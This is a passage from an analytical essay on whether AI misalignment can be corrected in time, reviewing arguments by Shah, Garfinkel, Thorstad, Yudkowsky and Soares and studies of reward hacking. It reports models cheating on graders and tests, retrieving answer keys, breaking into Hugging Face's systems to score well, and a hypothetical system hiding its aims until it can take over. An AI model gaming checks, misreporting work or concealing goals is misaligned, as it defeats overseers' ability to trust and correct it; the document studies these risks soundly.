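5. There is time to apply it before those systems are in a position to do catastrophic harm.

OpenAI's trouble with goblins illustrates how some of the conditions for correction can be met while others are not. The fault was harmless and the company wanted to remove it, but staff were slow to recognise it and the fix came too late for GPT-5.5. If the fault had been dangerous, the same delay could have led to the release of a defective system.

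The conclusion depends on all five conditions. Without the first, developers have nothing to learn from until it's too late. If nobody recognises the fault or cares to fix it, the early warning is wasted. A fix that stops working in stronger systems may be worse than none, because it makes people confident enough to build those systems. Finally, even a good fix has to be in place before the catastrophe to prevent it.

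Some invented numbers illustrate how much protection this offers. Suppose an observer thinks each condition is 90% likely to hold if the ones above it do. All five then hold with a probability of about 59%. If the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without correction, and correction removes the danger whenever all five conditions hold, a risk of about 8% remains. If each condition is only 80% likely, all five hold about a third of the time and the remaining risk is about 13%. The calculation assumes that correction is equally likely to succeed whether or not the danger is real. It therefore probably understates the remaining risk, since a system that hides its aims well is both more dangerous and harder to correct.

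Someone can expect Goodhart effects and instrumental convergence to cause trouble and still think that people will usually deal with it in time. Simpler versions of the argument for danger leave out this human response, and including it lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe. The estimate can't fall to zero unless every condition the view depends on is certain to hold.

### Who has a reason to fix a cheating model

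Companies' strongest motive for correcting failures is commercial. A coding model that marks work as finished when it has barely started wastes its users' time, and they can switch to a competitor. The company so has a reason to fix the fault even if it doesn't care about catastrophe. This may be why Greenblatt expects the faults he saw to decrease greatly within a year on similar tasks.

Garfinkel sees a broader shared interest in control. In Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, an interview from when GPT-4 was new, he contrasted AI safety with the lasting effects of agriculture and industry. Few people could have prevented those effects, because societies that refused to change fell behind the ones that did. But practically everyone wants AI systems to do what their users intend. If researchers develop a reliable and easy way to achieve this, or to tell which systems are unsafe,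 companies and governments will have every reason to adopt it. Shah made a similar point when his AI Impacts interviewers asked about racing between developers. Each side in a nuclear stand-off gains from being able to threaten the other, but an AI that caused human extinction would also kill its developers.

The commercial motive weakens when customers can't check what they are buying. Suppose a company asks two AI systems to assess whether a new chemical plant is safe. One reports that it couldn't settle several important questions. The other has the same gaps but covers them with a confident, well-organised report. Unless the customer can find the gaps, it may well prefer the second system, and competition will then reward the fault. This problem is severe in AI safety research. A fault can also harm people who aren't customers. OpenAI's customers lost nothing directly when its models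 attacked Hugging Face, so the pressure to prevent a repeat has to come from law, reputation or conscience as well as from sales.

Competition can hurry companies even when they want a safe product. Garfinkel gave the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened Google's dominance of web search and pushed Google to speed up work on its own chatbot, Bard. He thought both companies released their chatbots earlier than they would have otherwise, even though the chatbots still made up facts. But he doubted that this pressure would make a company release a product it believed had a 50% chance of killing everyone. He said that most people who run AI companies aren't sociopaths, and that they talk to governments that could stop them and their competitors together.

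Garfinkel found it easier to imagine a company ignoring a speculative 0.25% chance that a security flaw would lead to a major catastrophe. Over twenty releases, each with an independent risk of that size, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 5%. Competition between states could justify larger risks, because a country that falls behind may fear military defeat, and no higher authority can enforce an agreement to slow down. Garfinkel recalled reports that some Manhattan Project physicists feared the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but the project went ahead in the middle of a world war.

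### Patches that do not scale

Shah expected people to disagree most about whether researchers would fix the underlying cause of a failure. Others predicted that researchers would patch the surface problem, release the system again and hope that it worked. There is some history of this in machine learning, where researchers often try one change after another until the results look right.

Critics of Shah's optimism have pointed to the history of image generation. Until about 2014, the main test of an image model was likelihood, a measure of how well the model accounts for the whole range of real images. Researchers then developed generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones. GANs made much more convincing pictures but left out entire classes of image and scored poorly on likelihood. Researchers turned to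 new measures of image quality. Later work reduced the omissions, but largely through fixes that still left GANs well behind other models on likelihood. If AI safety followed this pattern, a known fault would remain despite a series of patches while the systems became steadily more powerful.

One reply is that GAN researchers wanted attractive pictures, and the missing classes didn't matter much for that purpose. People put more effort into a proper solution when a problem is serious and the evidence for it is strong. It is hard to believe that developers would ignore compelling evidence that any AI system above a certain size would kill everyone. To show that careless patching is dangerous, a critic needs cases in which it led to serious harm, and image generation doesn't provide one.

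This explains why researchers were careless when little was at stake, but it assumes that the evidence will be clear when the stakes are higher. Trying hundreds of designs until one passes is sensible as long as the bad ones fail in the laboratory. It stops working if a system can escape the laboratory, or can recognise a test and behave well until release. A superficial fix and a real one would then produce the same test results, and developers could choose the superficial one in good faith. Experiments on mitigations are the best evidence about how often this happens. Critics add that a single developer who doesn't understand the problem could cause a disaster. That worry is more serious if progress is sudden, since under gradual progress a careless developer's system would probably face others of similar ability.

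As evidence that researchers take problems seriously, Shah cited the large amount of work on fairness that began once someone noticed that AI systems treated some groups worse than others. Companies kept using those systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports his claims that researchers will notice problems and want to fix them, but it is much weaker evidence that the fixes will work, since hardly anyone thinks the problem of fairness is solved. Weighing benefits against harm in this way could justify releasing one cheating model after another. Each release might do more good than harm, yet the industry could reach systems capable of catastrophe without having found a way to stop the cheating.

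OpenAI removed the reward that caused the goblins and also gave GPT-5.5 a written instruction against them, which left the underlying tendency unchanged. Companies under pressure will often use such instructions first, because they take little effort and work at once.

### What Garfinkel and Shah have said since

Neither man has abandoned his position. Garfinkel told the podcast Hear This Idea that he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage. He stressed that nobody should hold such an estimate firmly, because there is no agreed method for making one. He still placed little weight on abstract arguments for danger, partly because similar arguments give wrong answers in other cases. But he thought that people concerned with AI's long-term effects should probably work on the risk from unsafe AI before anything else. Other harms,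 such as automation damaging democracy, seemed more likely to him, but he could see more clearly how extra safety work might change the outcome.

Shah's view has become more qualified. In 2023, according to 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and trying to fairly hear out both*, he thought nobody had a very compelling argument that AI built through machine learning would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe by default. In December 2025 he said on the same podcast that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but that ordinary methods would probably prevent it. He still expected developers to see many of the problems in advance and do something about them. His 90% estimate in 2019 concerned a world without a special effort to make AI safe, while his more recent optimism is about a world in which companies employ teams like his own.

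Shah now gives reasons for caution about whether a fix will carry over to stronger systems. At some point, AI systems will become strong enough to take over, and a system that knew where that point lay could behave well until it got there. Safety methods have to work before and after that point, but developers can test them only before it. He also said that the good behaviour of current models was not much evidence about future ones, because his original worry was about overseeing systems whose reasoning people can't follow, and current models don't yet pose that problem. By the same logic, a successful repair to a current model should reassure people only a little.

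Mild faults may not come before serious ones, because gradual progress in ability doesn't guarantee gradual change in behaviour. Shah told Wiblin that the next model was unlikely to bring a surprise jump in capability, since progress had been fairly smooth. But he said a model's tendency to misbehave depends on details of the later stages of training, where small changes can have large effects. A model only slightly more capable than its predecessor could therefore have a fault that the predecessor never showed. Shah's answer is to test for bad behaviour before every launch.

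Developers may also respond more slowly than the argument suggests. Shah described a model like Google's Gemini as a single product that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, from speed to fluency in many languages. A change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of the others. Companies can quickly adjust the filters around a model, but filters can't solve every problem, and changing the model itself takes much longer. He said companies care about safety but can make only a few such improvements at a time.

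AI that automates research could shorten the time available to correct failures. Shah expects it to speed up progress greatly, but he thinks the full acceleration would come years after the first automated researchers, because these would be expensive and inefficient. He also expects safety research to keep up. He thinks most of it consists of finding out what goes wrong with current models and running experiments to fix it, which is very similar to the work of making models more capable, so an AI that can do one should be able to do the other. Greenblatt disagrees because he finds that models do their worst work on questions whose answers are hard to check. Who is right depends on how much of safety research consists of such questions. Shah accepts that the two kinds of research differ considerably today but expects the difference to shrink.

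Shah is less hopeful about governance. Writing rules, auditing companies and reaching agreements require different skills from research, and AI systems that are good at research may not have them. Even if they do, he suspects that people who work on governance will be less willing than researchers to use AI to speed up their work.

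## The view that present failures say little about catastrophe

Greenblatt and Shah draw opposite lessons from the faults of current models, but some people think those faults show little about the risk of catastrophe. Some of those who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe think a model's cheating on a coding test is almost no evidence about whether AI could ever overpower humanity. Some who do expect a catastrophe think today's models are too weak for their behavior, good or bad, to show what a dangerous system would do.

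### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad builds the sceptical case by distinguishing three claims in discussions of instrumental convergence: *Goal Realization* (power would help with many goals), *Goal Pursuit* (many agents are likely to seek it) and *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* (they are likely to seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity). He thinks defenders of Carlsmith's argument have mostly given reasons for the first two, which are weaker.

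A common argument for the strongest claim is that developers will release misaligned systems and that misaligned systems will want to take over. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" covers too much. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow anyone. The argument works only if the misalignment is far worse, and he describes two kinds that would be bad enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, a system sees much less wrong with disempowering people than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it sees something wrong with disempowering people but values another goal so highly that the gain outweighs the harm. For example, a system might count human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 points and each finished task as a gain of one point. If taking control would let it finish a million more tasks, the gain would be 1,000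 times the loss.

Thorstad then asks whether the known failures show faults this severe. Some come from misspecified rewards, where the developers rewarded the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Others come from *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system learns a goal that works in training but goes wrong in new conditions. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys. Another learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, and cut down whole forests elsewhere.

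These cases, in which systems pursue the wrong thing, support at most Goal Pursuit, because they suggest that a system may pursue something useful, such as keys, more than its designers wanted. None of them shows a system that would accept enormous harm to others to get it. Thorstad also points out that many of the examples depend on very simple systems. The key-collecting agent had no concept of what keys were for, whereas any current language model can explain why hoarding them doesn't serve their purpose. He expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train in more varied conditions.

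Thorstad makes a similar point about rewards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives every living person tumours so that it can test its drugs. This would be a danger if developers had to write the goal into the system as a bare formula. But language models already have a great deal of information about what people mean and what they consider wrong. Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI chat model, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

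### Whether the agents of 2026 change this

GPT-4o's answer shows that the model could recognise the right thing to say. It is much weaker evidence of what a model will do when it has a task to finish, tools to use and a grader to satisfy. Rogero reproduces 2025 figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on how often cheating occurred under differently worded instructions. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and stayed at 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added. It was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Telling the model that researchers would use its work against Alzheimer's disease lowered the rate only to 70%. Rogero also finds that recent agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while mentioning it in their reasoning.

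So, at least on tasks like these, models often break rules they know. This weakens Thorstad's inference that a model with moral understanding would be less likely to exploit a badly specified goal, since some of the most capable models exploit such goals even when their instructions forbid it. His point about simple systems is also much weaker now, because the recent cases involve commercial models that can explain exactly what their users want.

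Thorstad gives the example of a bank that his scruples would stop him from robbing. The attack on Hugging Face, which came the month after his paper, bears more directly on this example, because breaking into another company's computers to do well on a test looks more like robbing a bank than drawing a salary. Respect for other people's property did not stop the models in that case, though it remains unclear whether they gave it any weight.

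Thorstad can accept all this and still deny that anyone has established Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Seeking access to pass a test is very different from seeking control over humanity, and a system that would do the first might refuse to do the second. Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who has strongly criticized these models, doesn't attribute their overselling to coherent misaligned goals. Some experimental evidence also suggests that cheating can stay fairly narrow. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers tested whether training models on tasks with exploitable graders produced dangerous tendencies beyond the cheating itself, as Cotra's argument suggests it might. The results were consistent with models having learned to seek apparent success, but the habit spread only to a limited extent, to tasks similar to those in training. The researchers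 found some of the pattern confusing.

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a 2026 essay by a writer who is fairly optimistic about alignment, offers an explanation that doesn't involve a desire for power. Suppose a model in training has tried every honest way to fix a program. A human programmer would go back to the client and admit defeat. But many training tasks may contain no client, real or simulated, so admitting defeat is never rewarded. Even where developers reward a model for saying that a task is impossible, they may do so only on short tasks, where a missing file makes the problem obvious. The model then learns that after hours of work, it is rewarded only if it keeps going. If the task itself is faulty, keeping going may mean attacking the grader. Faulty tasks are common even in careful work. About a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems,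 contained errors.

The essay presents this as a guess, without direct evidence of how companies build their training tasks. A company could check its prediction that four to ten people, given a fair sample of 10% or 20% of the training tasks, could probably find the cause of the cheating within a month or two. If so, the cause is ordinary and developers may be able to remove it. But an ordinary cause can still produce a dangerous habit. A system that has learned never to stop, whatever the obstacle, has learned something close to rapid swamping, though so far only on the scale of a single task.

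Thorstad's critique also has a limit. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that an earlier paper of his, and a related one by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, are mainly negative. They find a lack of support for the idea that agents will seek power, including in mathematical theorems on the subject, but don't offer a comprehensive argument that agents won't. A reader with other reasons for concern can therefore accept all of these criticisms and remain concerned.

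Thorstad's conclusion gives current systems a larger role than sceptics usually do. He agrees with Gallow that nobody can show that AI will seek power in a harmful way from almost no assumptions about its nature. The argument requires facts about how developers build systems, how well those systems learn values and what they train on. Present models are the main source of such facts.

### Why weak systems might mislead

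The pessimists who distrust evidence from current models give several different reasons, and recent events have not been equally kind to them.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from late 2023, argues that the old fears are about a different kind of system, one that can, like people, model the world, form long-range plans and hide them. The essay accepts critics' argument that language models contain nothing like a schemer plotting inside the network, but concludes only that language models are not the dangerous kind. Similarly, someone who studied gorillas would not learn much about winning arguments with humans. On this account, the limits that stop current models from making great discoveries by themselves also make them safe. Companies are trying to remove those limits, and would remove the safety along with them, perhaps through a change so small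 that nobody noticed its importance.

The essay also claims that developers could scale language models up a thousandfold without the models gaining agency. That looks doubtful now that language models run long projects and have attacked outside computers. New training methods may have already turned them into the kind of system the essay warned about, in which case evidence about them is relevant after all. A reviewer of the essay had already called its thesis overstated, because existing AI probably captures some of the key abilities of the human brain. But the reviewer still accepted a weaker version, that the theories predicting catastrophe from powerful AI also predict roughly the degree of good behaviour people see in weaker AI, so this behaviour does little to refute them.

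Cotra was fairly unconvinced by the experiments people had cited to her as evidence about the risk, because the models of 2022 didn't understand their own situation. In *Appendices*, she compared studying such models to aliens studying mice to learn about humans, and wrote that the aliens would probably do better to reason from what they already believed. She called the comparison deliberately extreme and thought researchers had far more hope than the aliens of designing useful experiments.

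The comparison with mice fits much less well in 2026, because current models have some understanding of who is testing them and why. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published test it was taking and looked for the answers online. It recovered and decoded the answer key in two runs and failed in sixteen others. This is a crude form of the behaviour Cotra said she couldn't study because models were incapable of it. Researchers now know that a model that understands its situation will sometimes exploit a grader, but they still have to guess what a much stronger model would do.

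### The first system that could win

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give a reason that still applies as models improve. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into two periods. In the first, called *Before*, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing the systems' goals. In the second, called *After*, they could do both, so they must never want to. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period but need them to work in the second, as Shah also accepts.

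The argument depends on what a system could gain by misbehaving. A passage from the book's online supplement, which a commenter reproduced under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of people who are thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of their country. As a test, they first make him the mock dictator of a town, and he behaves perfectly. But the townspeople were watching and could have beaten him up or refused him the job, so he would have gained nothing by abusing his power. His good behaviour therefore doesn't show whether he is honest or is ambitious and willing to wait.

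This argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. Bob could rise through twenty posts, each slightly more powerful than the last, and there would still be a first post from which nobody could remove him. Gradual progress makes the last test before that point more like the real situation, but the two still differ because the test takes place while removal is possible.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wrote the post and works on alignment, replied that there would be many generations of Bobs, starting with jobs of a few minutes and then taking on the work of an intern, a manager and a mayor. The argument works only if all of them hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak found very unlikely. He expected failures of increasing size, and thought that if people did lose control, they would have "had many shots and missed them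 all". He also doubted that a model would come to want to take over the world, feel allied with its successors and wait several generations for one that could succeed.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, dispute this division. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) gives Microsoft as an example of something between helplessness and total power, since it would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. If AI systems spend years in that middle range, they will be able to resist people in some matters and not in others, and people will see which systems resist.

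These replies refute the idea that nothing before the crucial moment is informative, but they are weaker against the narrower claim, which concerns only systems that prefer to wait. A moderately capable system might try for power with, for example, a 10% chance of success because it expects its developers to replace it with something stronger. That attempt would warn people, but mainly about hasty systems. Training that punished the attempt could remove the motive, or it could teach later systems to wait. A system that had learned to wait would look the same as a reformed one until it had a good chance of winning. Another commenter told Barak that even if developers caught many failures along the way, missing one at the last level of capability would be enough for catastrophe.

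Yudkowsky and Soares add that people may not know how to interpret the warnings they do get. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* gives the example of the *Titan*, a submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its owner, OceanGate, had fitted sensors to the hull and cited them in reply to critics. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company made several more deep dives without trouble. In June 2023, the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

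This is a strong example of people wasting an informative warning. The data from the safe dives contained evidence of the coming failure, and engineers with a better theory of carbon-fibre hulls could have used it. If AI is similar, researchers should study weak systems harder. However, the comparison fails in one respect that favours the pessimists. Monitoring a hull doesn't change how it behaves, but an AI that can detect testing may stop the worrying behaviour wherever people can see it and keep the tendency.

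### A complaint about evidence

Barnett and his colleagues object that such a theory can be made to fit any result. Millions of people use AI models every day, mostly without harm, but Yudkowsky and Soares discount this because developers trained the models to sound friendly. Yet they cite blackmail in experiments, cheating on code and flattery of users as evidence that AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and his colleagues reply that these vices are recognisably human and fairly rare. They compare suspicion of friendly models to suspicion of a worker who brings cookies to the office. He might be generous or he might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

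The complaint is partly right. Discounting friendly words is reasonable, because training rewards them and a model would therefore produce them whatever else it had learned. But the same standard applies to cheating. If a training task rewarded a model for fooling the grader, a model with no deeper ambitions would learn to fool graders too. Such cheating is no better as evidence of alien drives than politeness is as evidence of goodwill. (The cookie comparison also leans on long experience of office workers, and nobody has comparable experience of superhuman AI.)

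An observation helps decide between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. Even an alarming observation favors neither side if both predicted it with equal confidence.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an observer gives a 50% probability to each of two hypotheses about what happens when developers correct a fault in an AI system. The first is "faults are removed when found". The second is "faults are hidden when found", meaning that correction mostly teaches systems to conceal the fault. The table shows how likely each of three observations would be under each hypothesis, and what the observer should believe after each observation.

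| Observation | Probability if faults are removed | Probability if faults are hidden | New probability of "hidden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early systems cheat visibly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| A worse form of the fault returns after a fix | 0.3 | 0.7 | 70% |
| No worse form returns after a fix | 0.7 | 0.3 | 30% |

The 70% comes from counting outcomes in 100 possible worlds, with faults removed in 50 and hidden in the other 50. A worse form returns in 15 of the first 50 (30%) and 35 of the second 50 (70%). The observer therefore sees a return in 50 worlds, and faults are hidden in 35 of those, or 70%. Early cheating appears in 47.5 worlds of each group, so seeing it leaves the observer's estimate that faults are hidden at 50%.

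Christiano and Cotra expected systems to exploit their graders, and Shah expected early systems to fail in ways that fell short of disaster, so cheating by current models can't do much to settle the dispute between them. It does count against anyone who thought that training would easily give people what they asked for, which is why *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* expresses surprise at the persistence of the cheating.

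Behaviour after a correction is better evidence than the first failure, but only while hiding is imperfect. If systems became good enough at concealment that a visible return had a probability of 0.3 on either hypothesis, seeing one would again change nothing. If the probability under "hidden" fell to 0.1 while the other stayed at 0.3, a clean record would raise the probability of hiding from 50% to about 56%. This seems to be the kind of reasoning Barnett and his colleagues complain about. But anyone who relies on it also has to accept that a visible return would lower the probability of hiding to 25%, so they can't fairly count both a clean record and a fresh failure as support for the same fear.

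The correction also has to act on the system's tendency to misbehave, but many corrections only remove an opportunity to do so. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI patched an internal system that its models had been exploiting, and Rogero reports that the models found another way to use it within days. Both hypotheses predict this result, because patching the software doesn't change the models' tendencies.

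## Whether proxy gaming grows with capability

Thorstad expects models to misinterpret their goals less often as they become more capable. Christiano and Cotra expect more capable models to find more ways to get a grader's approval without doing the work. Both could be right, because more capable models are better at both inferring what people want and finding loopholes. Researchers have tried to measure which effect is larger, first in controlled experiments with small models and more recently with commercial coding agents.

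### How a rising score can hide a worse result

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Its predictions are accurate enough that selecting high-scoring answers improves quality at first, but a long enough search will find answers that score well because of errors in the predictions.

OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured proxy gaming in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the score from a large reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, optimised a language model against these proxies, and tracked the scores from both the proxies and the large model.

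One of their methods was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means harder optimisation. They measured how far this moved the output from that of the starting model using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 when n is 1,000 and about 10 when n is 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R follows this formula:

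R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. The table shows an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.1. For simplicity, the proxy score rises by one point for each unit of d, and the starting model scores zero on both measures.

| d | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
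| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 5 and falls back to its starting value at d = 10, while the proxy score keeps rising. Beyond d = 10, the optimised model is worse than the original. Someone who sees only the proxy score has no sign that anything is wrong. A better proxy moves the peak to a larger d. If β were 0.05, the true reward would peak at d = 10, where the whole gain was lost before, with a value of 5.

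These values of d are larger than any that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n, where the maximum was about 3.2. Reaching a d of 5 would mean choosing among roughly 200 billion answers. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, R = d(α − β log d), with its own values of α and β.

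The fall in true reward shows that the proxies had errors more damaging than simple random noise. If a proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would keep rising as the proxy was optimised, though by less than the proxy score suggested.

Contrary to their expectations, Gao and colleagues found that larger language models did not exploit the proxy sooner. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. The larger model started out better and gained less from the optimisation. In this experiment, gaming grew with the amount of optimisation and hardly at all with the size of the model. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes in most of this work, and these were GPT-3 models, which didn't plan around a grader as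 recent agents do.

Later research found the same pattern in newer methods that train a model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, which suggests that capability can reduce the crudest kind of gaming. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats accurate scaling laws as a goal, and notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the effect depends on the amount of preference data. Developers therefore know the general shape of the curve but would struggle to predict where it will peak for a new model.

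### Abrupt changes in small agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, reached a less reassuring result about size. They trained agents in simulations of road traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic and blood glucose control, and in the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these simulations, along with the true reward each was meant to represent. They then made the agents' neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger, depending on the simulation.

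As the agents became larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, it fell abruptly as the agents switched to a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the motorway, but stranded the passengers in the stopped cars.

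Pan and colleagues also found that giving agents longer training, finer control or better information could lower the true reward. But greater capability did not always lower it. In the game Riverraid, they rewarded agents for surviving while firing as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored higher on both the proxy and the true reward.

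These results complicate the claim that gradual progress will produce mild failures before serious ones. The networks grew gradually, with no jump in capability, yet their behaviour changed suddenly. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends will not catch every case. This supports Shah's later warning that a model only slightly more capable than its predecessor could have a new fault. The results don't refute his original argument, because a sudden failure in a weak system still does little damage. Such a failure is dangerous if it happens in a system that people already trust with something important. Pan and colleagues could see each drop in the true reward because they had written that reward down, which developers of commercial models can rarely do.

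### Coding agents under test

A good test of gaming has to separate cheating from honest success. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks from two established benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and altered the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the instructions implied 2. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating.

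When one test value was altered, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks, which involve large existing programs, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve short, self-contained functions. More capable models generally cheated more, but among Claude models, the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

The wording of the prompt also affected how often models cheated. On one version of the LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one. The strict prompt also cut the cheating rate of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from more than 85% to 33%. This seems to conflict with the METR figures from 2025, in which instructions against cheating hardly helped, perhaps because METR's prompts didn't say what to do if honest methods failed. The strict prompt used by Zhong and colleagues told the model to stop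 and explain why the tests were wrong. On SWE-bench, giving GPT-5 a way to hand the task back to a person reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%. This fits the suggestion in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* that models cheat partly because training never rewarded them for giving up. But the same option reduced cheating much less in Opus 4.1.

Unlike studies of impossible tasks, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested whether models take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. The 13 models worked on realistic jobs with many steps, such as searching a 50-megabyte log for certain records. The honest method for that job takes about eight operations. In one run, o3 found an index left in the folder for the grader and copied the answers in two operations.

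The models exploited such openings at rates ranging from zero, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Capability doesn't explain the differences well. Opus 4.5 and o3 completed the most tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, yet their exploit rates were zero and 11.8%. The samples were small because each test run was expensive, and Thaman warns against drawing strong conclusions from small differences between models.

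*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured gaming as the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. The agents had to write 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small data-reading tool to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied widely, and more capable models had smaller gaps. Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

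In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and zero on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search program selected for the visible score, so it chose the table. Something similar happens in the best-of-n experiments, where the proxy is a reward model instead of a set of tests.

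Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that each worked alone but failed in combination. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but the agent may have been trying to write a sound program and lacked the skill. The shrinking gap therefore shows that better models write better software, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they have become more honest.

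Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model for it, reports the opposite trend in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026). An AI auditor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on a benchmark built from real bugs that programmers had already fixed. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the existing fix, usually from the public web, instead of working one out.

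Cursor then removed the project histories and restricted internet access. On a related benchmark covering several programming languages, this lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 by 0.3 points, Opus 4.7 by 4.3 and Opus 4.8 by 9.1, all at maximum effort. The drop did not grow between GPT-5.4 (3.8 points) and GPT-5.5 (3.4 points) at comparable settings. Cursor is a vendor with an interest in how people rank coding models and in promoting its own private benchmark, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on the first benchmark, at 20.7 points. A more serious problem is that looking up a published fix is ordinary good practice for a programmer, and counts as gaming here only because the test was supposed to measure whether the model could find the fix itself. Jain adds that models looked for such shortcuts more often when told to keep working without stopping.

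### When cheating distorts the measure of capability

Testing whether gaming grows with capability requires measuring capability, and gaming can spoil that measurement. METR (2026) ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR does this with more than a hundred coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

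GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR gave no percentage, but its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement, and other evidence led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

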